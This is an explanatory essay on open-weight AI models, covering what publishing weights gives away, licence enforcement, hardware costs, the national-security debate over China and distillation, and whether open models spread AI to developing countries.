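# Open-weight AI models as a way of sharing AI with the world, and the national-security objections

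## What does a developer give away when it publishes a model's weights?

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone in any country can then download the model and run or alter it on their own computers. Meta made the practice prominent with its Llama models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended it in July 2024 as good for the world and for American security. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, and lists Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

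Supporters see publishing a model's weights as a way of sharing AI with people who could never afford to build it. Opponents object that American developers are handing technology to China, or that Chinese models endanger those who adopt them. Either case is hard to judge without knowing what the published file contains and what a person needs to use it.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

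A language model is a very long calculation. Software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights in billions of multiplications and additions, and converts the result into the next word or piece of a word. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the predictions improve. The weights are the expensive part, but they are only numbers and do nothing by themselves. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that a user also needs software to carry out the calculation, though anyone with the weights can usually rewrite that software quite simply.

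The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI run their main models on computers they control. Customers send requests and get answers through a chat page or an API (a connection between the customer's software and the developer's machines), but they never hold the model. The developer can watch the traffic, block an account, or replace the model with a newer one.

Open-source models are at the other end. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that the developer release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and a detailed account of the training data. The raw data need not all be public. For example, a hospital could withhold patient records if it described them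 well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some people in the open-source world wanted all the data released, but the Initiative replied that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit laboratories, passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed, according to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*.

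Open-weight models lie in between, because their weights are public but their training data and training code usually are not. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that most models people call open are of this kind. Journalists and companies often call them "open source" anyway. Lv (2026) did so in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, although the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials.

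### What a downloader can do

The simplest use of published weights is to run the model without any contact with its developer, so the user's documents stay on machines that the user controls. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a rescue drone with a small model on board avoids the delay of contacting a distant data centre and keeps working if the connection fails.

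A downloader can also inspect the model, which outsiders cannot do with a closed one. Researchers can read every weight and record the model's internal calculations as it answers. This reveals less than reading a program's source code, because the weights come with no explanation of what they are for. They also come with no record of their origins, and Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models' outputs they used in training. As a result, a downloader often cannot tell where a model's refusal habits or point of view came from.

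Publishing a model's weights also lets users alter the model. They can fine-tune it, which means changing the weights by training it further on new examples, such as legal documents or text in a language the developer neglected. They can also remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Another use is distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model in January 2025, training smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta to imitate R1's step-by-step reasoning. Distillation does not strictly require the original model's weights. Stanford researchers built Alpaca in 2023 by training a Llama model on answers they had collected from ChatGPT. But the developer of a closed model can try to detect such collection and block it, while the publisher of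 an open model cannot monitor the copies that other people run.

Finally, a downloader can pass the model on, altered or not. One case from July 2026 involved GLM-5.2, a model published by Z.ai in China. The American chip company NVIDIA published its own compressed version. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, then used NVIDIA's version to investigate an intrusion into its own systems.

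### What does not come with the file

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using more than 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to its announcement, reposted as *Meta has released and open-sourced Llama 3.1 in three different sizes*. Anyone who downloads the model gets the result of that training, but Meta keeps the chips and the training text. Without the data and the training code, nobody can rebuild the model from scratch, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*. A rival that wants to train a better model must still find its own data, machines and engineers.

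It is less clear how much know-how a developer gives away. Developers usually publish a technical report, and they have to make the model's design public for others to run the weights. With Kimi K3, Moonshot also released three pieces of its training infrastructure. A competent laboratory can learn a good deal from such material, but not what the developer tried and abandoned, which may be more valuable.

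Publishing one model's weights doesn't commit a developer to publishing the next version's. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that Alibaba has experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud service, while Moonshot moved from closed to open models after its first Kimi model attracted little interest. Someone who builds a business or a public service on open models therefore keeps what they have already downloaded but depends on the developer for improvements.

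### Why nobody can take it back

Weights are an ordinary computer file, and every copy works as well as the first. The developer can delete its own download page, but it cannot delete the copies other people have saved. In 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted unofficial copies of the first Llama model. Henderson and Lemley recount that the company eventually gave up because new copies kept appearing and some recipients contested the requests.

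If a flaw comes to light after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it. This permanence is much of the attraction for users, because no price rise, policy change or government order to the developer can switch off a model that is already on their own machines. It also means that a developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to publish it. Özcan and colleagues conclude that developers should open their most advanced models only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. That argument has force even if the risks are probably small, but it counts only the harm from a mistaken release and leaves out what people lose while they wait.

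### What a licence can enforce

Developers release weights under licences, most of which impose few restrictions. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% carried permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow nearly any use, including resale. Only about a fifth had a policy listing forbidden uses. DeepSeek included such clauses in the licence for its V3 model but dropped them a month later for R1. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) links this change to developers' uncertainty about clauses that no court has tested.

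The stricter licences are legally weak. A software licence normally relies on copyright, so anyone who breaks its terms loses permission to copy the software and can be sued. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably can't be copyrighted under American law, because an automated process produces them and because they are functional, more like a procedure than a text. Developers would then have to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who gets the file from a friend or another website may not have agreed to anything. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use rules, despite clear evidence that people were breaking them. Their view of copyright is well argued, but it is a prediction rather than settled law, and the Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers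 weights.

A licence is harder to enforce abroad. The developer has to find out who is using the model, show that the user accepted the terms, and persuade a court that has power over that user. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Llama models for military purposes. Honest users can learn from such a ban what the developer wants, but nobody should rely on it to stop an army.

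Licences do constrain established companies. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, require a business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. A firm that runs K3 only for its own staff does not have to sign or pay anything. Nearly every large cloud company exceeds the revenue threshold, as Interconnected notes, and American firms have been signing. Databricks, an American firm that offers Kimi models, in turn forbids its customers to use them or their outputs to build competing AI systems. These companies publish their prices, have legal departments and want Moonshot's next model, so Moonshot can find them and can withhold that model if they break the terms.

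### How much memory a model needs

The right to run a model is worth little without a machine that can hold it. The weights have to sit in fast memory while the model works, normally the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The amount follows from one multiplication:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is a single weight. Developers commonly store each one in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so it needs 405 billion × 2 bytes, or 810 gigabytes (GB). Engineers can shrink the file by rounding the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte and the same model needs about 203 GB. Collabnix's *Llama 3.1 405B, 70B, 8B with multilinguality and long context* gives the figures for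 the three Llama sizes. The last row of the table uses the same calculation for Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained to work at 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | – | – | 1,400 GB |

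Four gigabytes fits on an ordinary laptop. The 405-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on two of NVIDIA's H200 data-centre GPUs, which hold 141 GB each. Kimi K3 is much larger, at 1.56 terabytes (1,560 GB). That is somewhat more than the simple calculation gives because, according to a breakdown by the chipmaker AMD (2026), some parts of the model stay at 16 bits and the 4-bit parts carry extra scaling factors.

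K3's design saves computation but not memory. Moonshot divided most of the model into 896 blocks called experts, and each token uses only 16 of them, plus two that are always active. The model therefore uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. All the experts have to stay loaded because the next token may need different ones.

Running a model also takes memory beyond what the weights occupy, mainly to store intermediate results for the text processed so far. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 504 kilobytes per token, based on the figures in ApX's *Llama 3.1 405B*. A text of 128,000 tokens, the longest the model accepts, would therefore need about 65 GB, and a second user with an equally long text would need another 65 GB. For K3, AMD estimates that a single text of a million tokens needs around 15 GB more on each of eight GPUs.

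K3 needs at least eight top-end GPUs, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. They recommend several eight-GPU machines for real traffic. The cloud company Hyperstack reports that Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips. Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 6.5 terabytes of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter, because the software must also keep track of how to adjust each weight. Engineers at the data company Snowflake fine-tuned the model on one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs, largely by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones.

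### Receiving the file and using it well

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with an internet connection and enough disk space can download them, including people the developer would have refused. Using the model well also requires chips, electricity, engineers, and data worth fine-tuning on. A large Chinese technology company and a rural clinic can both download K3's 1.56 terabytes, but only the company is likely to own a machine that can run it. The clinic can run an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop, or pay one of the firms that host K3, seven of which were already selling access on the day of release. If it pays a host, it is still sending requests to someone else's computer, but it can choose which firm to use.

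The debate over open models often treats obtaining a model and benefiting from it as the same thing. Critics still need to show that Chinese laboratories gained something they lacked by downloading an American model, and advocates need to show that downloads in poor countries made people there better off. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly write that download counts and numbers of derivative models are easy to collect, but that the outcome depends on who controls the hardware and software that turn a model into a useful service.

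## Does publishing American models help China catch up?

Zuckerberg defended Meta's July 2024 release of Llama 3.1 in an essay published the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that open models would bring the benefits of AI to more people around the world and stop a few companies from holding all the power. Pablo Chavez, a former Google policy executive who analysed the essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, took him to mean that AI is a basic good, like water or education, and that countries without it will fall behind.

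Meta also had a commercial motive. OpenAI charges for its models, so it has to protect them. Meta mainly wanted models for its own products, as Chavez explains, and did not want to depend on a supplier that might grow strong enough to threaten its advertising business. Giving Llama away cost it little revenue. This motive doesn't make Zuckerberg's argument wrong, but it helps explain why Meta changed course when its business plans changed.

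Zuckerberg also answered the objection that China would download the models. He expected China to steal closed models anyway, because its spies are skilled, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are poorly protected. So he argued that closing American models would leave the best AI to a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups and universities would miss out. The US might even lose its lead, which he attributed to open and decentralised innovation. He thought an open ecosystem, with leading companies working closely with the government and allies, would give the US a lasting first-mover advantage.

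Most of this argument depends on the claim that China will steal every American model anyway. If that is true, publishing the models gives China nothing it wouldn't otherwise get, and any benefit to Americans is a net gain.

### Would China steal closed models anyway?

Some people who want much more secrecy, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, agree with Zuckerberg about how weak security was in 2024. Aschenbrenner's *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, points out that Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected AI laboratory, admitted to being on the lowest of five security levels. Only the highest would give it even a chance against a determined effort by a leading state. The levels correspond to those in a study of how to protect weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research institute. Aschenbrenner also describes a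 Google employee charged with stealing AI code, who had got it out by pasting it into a note-taking app and saving the notes as PDFs. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, went further and assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night.

Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion to Zuckerberg's. He thought the laboratories could protect themselves if they tried, though they would need government help to stop an all-out Chinese effort. Perhaps a few dozen people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and some trading firms already keep secrets that a competitor could learn in an hour's conversation. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, suggests that security against an all-out Chinese effort could take five years of research and a huge investment. So theft was a serious danger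 in 2024 and probably remained one for years afterwards, but developers could reduce it.

Publishing an American model guarantees that the Chinese state and every company and laboratory in China can have it on the first day. Spies might fail to steal it, take months, or withhold it from firms like DeepSeek. Suppose an American model is eight months ahead of anything in China, and there is a 50% chance that spies steal it two months after training ends. China's expected gain from theft is then half of six months, or three months, whereas immediate publication gives it all eight. Theft would gain China as much as publication only if it were certain and immediate.

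This calculation leaves out what Americans gain from publication, which was half of Zuckerberg's point. But it shows that the argument "they will steal it anyway" depends on how likely theft is, and Zuckerberg didn't estimate that.

### What the hawks wrote about open weights

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an op-ed in the Washington Post in the same week as Zuckerberg's essay. He called for a US-led coalition of democracies and strong defences against the theft of weights and training data. But he also wanted "open-sourced models" to be readily available to developers in the coalition's countries, because this would add to America's advantage. Business Insider's *Sam Altman, under fire from Elon Musk, has now offered his own* (2024) treated this as a vision of open-source AI. Altman did not explain how anyone would keep a published model inside the coalition, and it is hard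 to see how they could.

Aschenbrenner's chapter is about theft, and it doesn't call for a ban on open models. He wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe "doesn't do that much for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself, because China could use it to build the next one. He also expected open models to fall well behind as the leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods. That forecast has not held up well. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as an open-weight model with frontier-level performance.

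Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 statement on its website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, though he is often counted as an opponent of them. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the US has, and he called it "irrelevant" to this worry whether such a government's models are open. His second worry is misuse, for which he thinks open models may be riskier, and he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, he had argued that the US should stop China from getting millions of advanced chips, but he took no position on whether developers should publish weights.

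None of these texts contains the argument that American companies should stop publishing models because of China, though it follows fairly easily from some of them. Anyone who believes that the theft of a frontier model would be a disaster has the same reason to oppose publishing it, unless China can already match that model.

### How much of a lead does a release give away?

An American release saves Chinese developers roughly the time they would have needed to produce an equally good model themselves. If they would need eight months to match a hypothetical American model, publishing it today saves them eight months. If the American developer sells access for six months before publishing, the release saves them two months, and after eight months it saves them nothing. If chip shortages meant that they needed sixteen months, publishing after the same six-month wait would save them ten. A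 delay therefore offsets a smaller share of the gain when Chinese developers are moving slowly, as export controls are meant to ensure.

Llama 3.1 is a rough example. Five months after Meta released it, DeepSeek published V3, which beat the largest Llama on most tests in DeepSeek's own technical report. By that measure, Meta's release gave China a model of that quality about five months early, or more if Llama helped DeepSeek build V3. It may have helped somewhat, since DeepSeek had largely followed Llama's design for an earlier model, although it trained its own weights and V3's design was quite different. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older, so Meta's release had not eliminated the lead of the best closed models.

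These are estimates of what China could use, and they probably overstate how much American models would help it develop its own, since the weights come without the means to train the next model. But a Chinese laboratory that uses a free model avoids a training run on the chips that export controls try to deny it, so a laboratory that is short of chips gains more than one that has plenty.

The American models furthest ahead of China's are usually ones that have not yet been released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes unreleased models as targets for Chinese spies, particularly those that help with AI research. A company could protect these models carefully and still publish older ones with little harm to national security.

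### The Chinese military's use of Llama

The best-known evidence of harm is a November 2024 Reuters report, which Dawn published as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). It described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions on military matters. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer who used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare, and another about using Llama for policing.

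Meta replied that its licence forbade military use and that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised. It also called a single outdated model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, pointed out that the researchers had used only 100,000 dialogue records, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens ordinarily used in training.

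Pineau had an obvious interest in playing the case down, but the known facts support her. The researchers reported that ChatBIT did better than some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had put it into service. Llama 2 13B was also not hard to replace, since Alibaba published a Qwen model of similar size about two months later and reported better results. An American model with a much larger lead over Chinese models would matter more, though, and the same researchers could download it just as easily.

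The US military can use the same files. Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let American government agencies use its models, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. China's armed forces could already use them without Meta's permission.

### Distillation from closed models

Even if nobody steals a closed model's weights, rivals can try to distil it by training their own models on its answers. If this worked well enough, Zuckerberg would have been right that closing American models is futile, though for a reason he did not give.

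Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and American officials accused Moonshot of it in July. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, expressed doubts about the accusation against Moonshot. Outsiders can't easily check it by inspecting Kimi K3, because Moonshot published the model's weights without the training data.

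Amodei, whose company is one of the alleged victims of distillation, says it is a much cheaper way to improve a model than training from scratch. In his July 2026 statement, he estimated that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. If he is right, keeping a model closed preserves a short lead, which a developer can extend by also blocking distillation.

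There is now some evidence that safeguards against distillation work. In November 2026 Reuters reported delays at two Chinese developers, in a story The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible for the delay. Z.ai had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person said new American limits on computing power could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

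Those limits took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in data centres outside China without having to import them. The Commerce Department's new rule restricts their access to large amounts of this computing power by requiring licences. According to Reuters' sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

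This evidence is thin. It comes from anonymous people, only one of whom linked the delay to the safeguards, and it is too early to check the forecasts about computing power. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that same week, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Still, safeguards should not delay a company that could copy American models freely. The claim that "closing will not work" now looks too strong, because closing seems to slow Chinese developers down, though nobody outside those companies can measure well by how much.

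### What does closure cost the United States?

Zuckerberg expected startups and universities to suffer most if American developers kept their weights private. Startups can still pay for access to a closed model, but they lose control over the AI they use. Companies made this argument in an open letter in July 2026.

That letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on its website, says open models let an organisation choose a cheaper model for a simple job, keep control of its data and avoid being locked in to one provider. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August 2026, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Without open models, universities would arguably lose more than startups, because some of their research requires the weights themselves.

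However, American startups and universities can now also download Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would depend on Chinese developers for open models.

Closure has not cost the US its lead at the frontier, despite the prediction that it might. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed, and they still have the strongest ones. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta's recent models have fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Among open models, however, the US has lost the lead to China. Nobody can know how American AI would have developed if every company had published its weights.

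Meta's early start with open models did not give it a lasting advantage. Llama was among the first strong open models, and many developers built on it, but it "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley", according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). Developers like open models because they avoid lock-in, but that also makes it easy to switch to another model. Chavez pointed out in 2024 that neither Zuckerberg nor Altman had discussed China's growing community of open-source developers, which turned out to be a large omission.

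### Published weights in American export law

The Biden administration considered restricting open weights and decided against it. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time, but did not rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models and compare them with those that closed models and other technologies already pose.

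In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which for the first time required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, which makes sense because restricting a model's export achieves little when anyone can download an equally good one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

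The exemption for published weights gave companies an odd incentive to publish. A company would have needed a licence to send a powerful closed model to a data centre in many foreign countries, but could have avoided the requirement by publishing the model's weights. The department accepted this because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time, and no open model had yet crossed the threshold. The November 2026 rule restricts access to computing power, so it works whether or not American companies publish their models.

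### Meta's change of course

Zuckerberg began to qualify his position in July 2025, when he wrote in a post about "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of more advanced AI (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Meta hired a new research team and began to prioritize closed models that it could charge for, which made it more like the companies whose business model Zuckerberg had contrasted with his own.

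On 10 August 2026 Meta partly returned to releasing open-weight models. It published Muse Glimmer, a family of small models that run on a laptop and were distilled from its larger model, Muse Spark. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

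Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on the same day. He still wanted American models to spread as widely as possible, and he opposed restrictions on foreign open models. But he no longer argued that China would steal closed models anyway. He wrote that export controls on chips had slowed foreign laboratories and should continue. He also argued against government reviews that would delay American releases, because even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".

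The value Zuckerberg puts on two months is also a reason not to publish a model that is well ahead of China's, since immediate publication gave up eight months in the hypothetical above. He could reply that Muse Spark has no such lead, because Kimi K3 is already near the frontier and anyone can download it. That is a reasonable defence of this release, but it depends on how far China has already caught up, and it would not cover a future Meta model that was clearly the best in the world. He does propose giving the US government early versions of new models while they are still in training, which would preserve a head start for the government but not for American companies.

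His position on distillation raises a similar difficulty. He defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and thinks American open models cannot lead without it. The signatories of the July letter were more cautious, defending distillation as an ordinary technique but wanting targeted legal measures against unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. A general right to learn from other companies' models would help Meta catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would also help Moonshot and Z.ai do so. Even a right reserved for American developers would help Chinese companies if those developers published the results.

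## Do open models bring AI to developing countries?

When Zuckerberg promised in 2024 that open models would spread the benefits of AI around the world, the best-known ones were American. Most of the strongest are now Chinese, so whether the promise is kept depends largely on companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### How Chinese developers took the lead

Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese laboratories started by building on Llama. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a startup that grew out of a hedge fund, published R1, which came close to the best American models, was cheap to run, and carried the permissive MIT licence. The news caused NVIDIA the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

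Alibaba's Qwen models had been spreading for longer and with less attention. Alibaba published Qwen3 in April 2025 in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, the smallest of which can run on a phone. Alibaba says the models work in 119 languages. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. By then Baidu had published weights too, though its chief executive had been one of China's loudest defenders of closed models. By December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers.

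### Why they give the models away

Chinese companies have trouble getting foreigners to trust them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that Americans "just don't accept your API" if the company is Chinese. A firm that won't send its documents to a Chinese company's computers may still run the same model on its own computers. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded Z.ai's managers that publishing a model's weights could make a company famous and that paid services could follow. Alibaba similarly uses Qwen to draw customers to its cloud business.

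Chinese AI companies are also short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. A company with so few chips can't serve the whole world from its own data centres, but if it publishes its model's weights, others can run the model on their own chips. Outside developers also improve the model for free, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to it. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that eight of these chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on the day it came out.

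The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI since at least 2017, though mostly by creating favourable conditions for it. Meinhardt and colleagues think DeepSeek had little or no direct state support before its breakthrough. Officials seem to have embraced a strategy that the companies had good reasons to follow anyway.

China's leaders now present open-source AI as a gift to poorer countries. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, published as *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi urged countries to encourage open source and said China was committed to providing "international public goods" in AI. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six blocs, including the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not promise in the speech that Chinese companies would keep publishing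 their models' weights.

### Downloads and users

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and developers have made more than 200,000 altered versions of Qwen. Meinhardt and colleagues put the Chinese share at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, although the two counts may not use the same method. Neither figure shows where the downloaders live. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because an automated system can download one model thousands of times and a hospital that serves every ward from a single copy may count only once.

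Scientific papers give a better idea of who uses the models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) estimated that 37.1% of 2026 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used Chinese open models, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. In the latter group, 18.5% used other open models. Scientists are not typical users, and the sample isn't specific to poor countries, but much of the demand for Chinese open models may well come from China.

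Microsoft has the broadest data on AI use by country. Its method, described in *Tracking Global AI Usage* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), estimates the share of working-age people in 147 economies who used any generative AI product in a given period. It adjusts anonymised usage data from Microsoft's products for differences in devices, internet access and population. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the latest figures from IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's data. "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

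| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap grew while open models were improving quickly. It barely changed in relative terms, with people in the North about 1.75 times as likely to use AI at the start and 1.78 times at the end. Open models may still have helped, because the gap might have grown faster without them. Use also varies widely between countries within these averages. In the first quarter of 2026, 23.1% of working-age South Africans used generative AI but only 10.1% of Nigerians did, the news site iAfrica reported from the same data.

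### A free chatbot is not an open model

DeepSeek is the usual example of open models reaching poor countries. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions, and that it has 56% of the market in Belarus and 49% in Cuba. Microsoft attributes this partly to the open licence. But DeepSeek also offers a free chatbot that needs no credit card, and Huawei and other Chinese firms have promoted DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships and telecom services. American services also face restrictions in some of the countries where DeepSeek is most popular.

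Most of these people are probably using the chatbot, which sends their questions to DeepSeek's computers. A company can offer a free chatbot without publishing the model's weights, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. So the figures are good evidence that free Chinese AI reaches people whom American companies serve badly, but weak evidence that open weights reach them. Publishing the weights did help indirectly, by making DeepSeek famous and by letting Huawei offer the model through its own cloud in countries such as South Africa.

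National and regional language models are clearer examples of people using the weights themselves. Singapore's national AI programme built its flagship model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen3. Singapore is rich, but many speakers of those languages are not. In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI trained its Sunflower models on top of Qwen3 and reported the best comprehension of any model in most of the country's languages. Nigeria's government backed N-ATLaS, a model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English, which is based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Training a comparable model from scratch would have cost far more. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning, but they don't let customers download the resulting model and share it. It is much less clear how many people use these models.

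### What it costs to run one

Kimi K3 is among the strongest open models, and running it privately is expensive. In late November 2026, renting an NVIDIA B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour on an index quoted by The Business Times. Eight of them running all year would cost:

8 chips × $7.19 × 8,760 hours = about $504,000

Each chip has 288 GB of memory, so eight have 2,304 GB. K3's 4-bit weights take up 1,560 GB, which leaves 744 GB for the text that users are working on. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* prices an eight-chip B300 server at $544,280, or about 13 months' rent, before electricity, cooling and staff.

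Paying per request is far cheaper than renting a server for a small organisation. Moonshot's API charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute. A government office that sent 1,000 requests a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would pay about one cent per request, or about $3,800 a year. The rented server would become cheaper only above about 131,000 requests a day, if it could handle that many. If the model reasoned at length and wrote 5,000 tokens per request, the office would pay about $28,500 a year, and the break-even point would fall to about 17,700 requests a day.

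An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter fits on an ordinary laptop, so someone who already has a laptop pays for little more than electricity. However, the model is much less capable than K3.

### Electricity, skills and language

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions among the obstacles to adoption. It advises developing countries to adapt cheap "small AI" for particular tasks and local languages instead of building frontier models. Open weights suit this approach because a small team can download a model and fine-tune it. A laptop running a small model can also keep working through a short power cut, while a server with eight B300 chips draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load.

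The team still has to find good text in the local language, test the answers with people who speak it, and fix the system when it breaks. Alibaba's claim that Qwen3 supports 119 languages doesn't mean the model is equally good in all of them.

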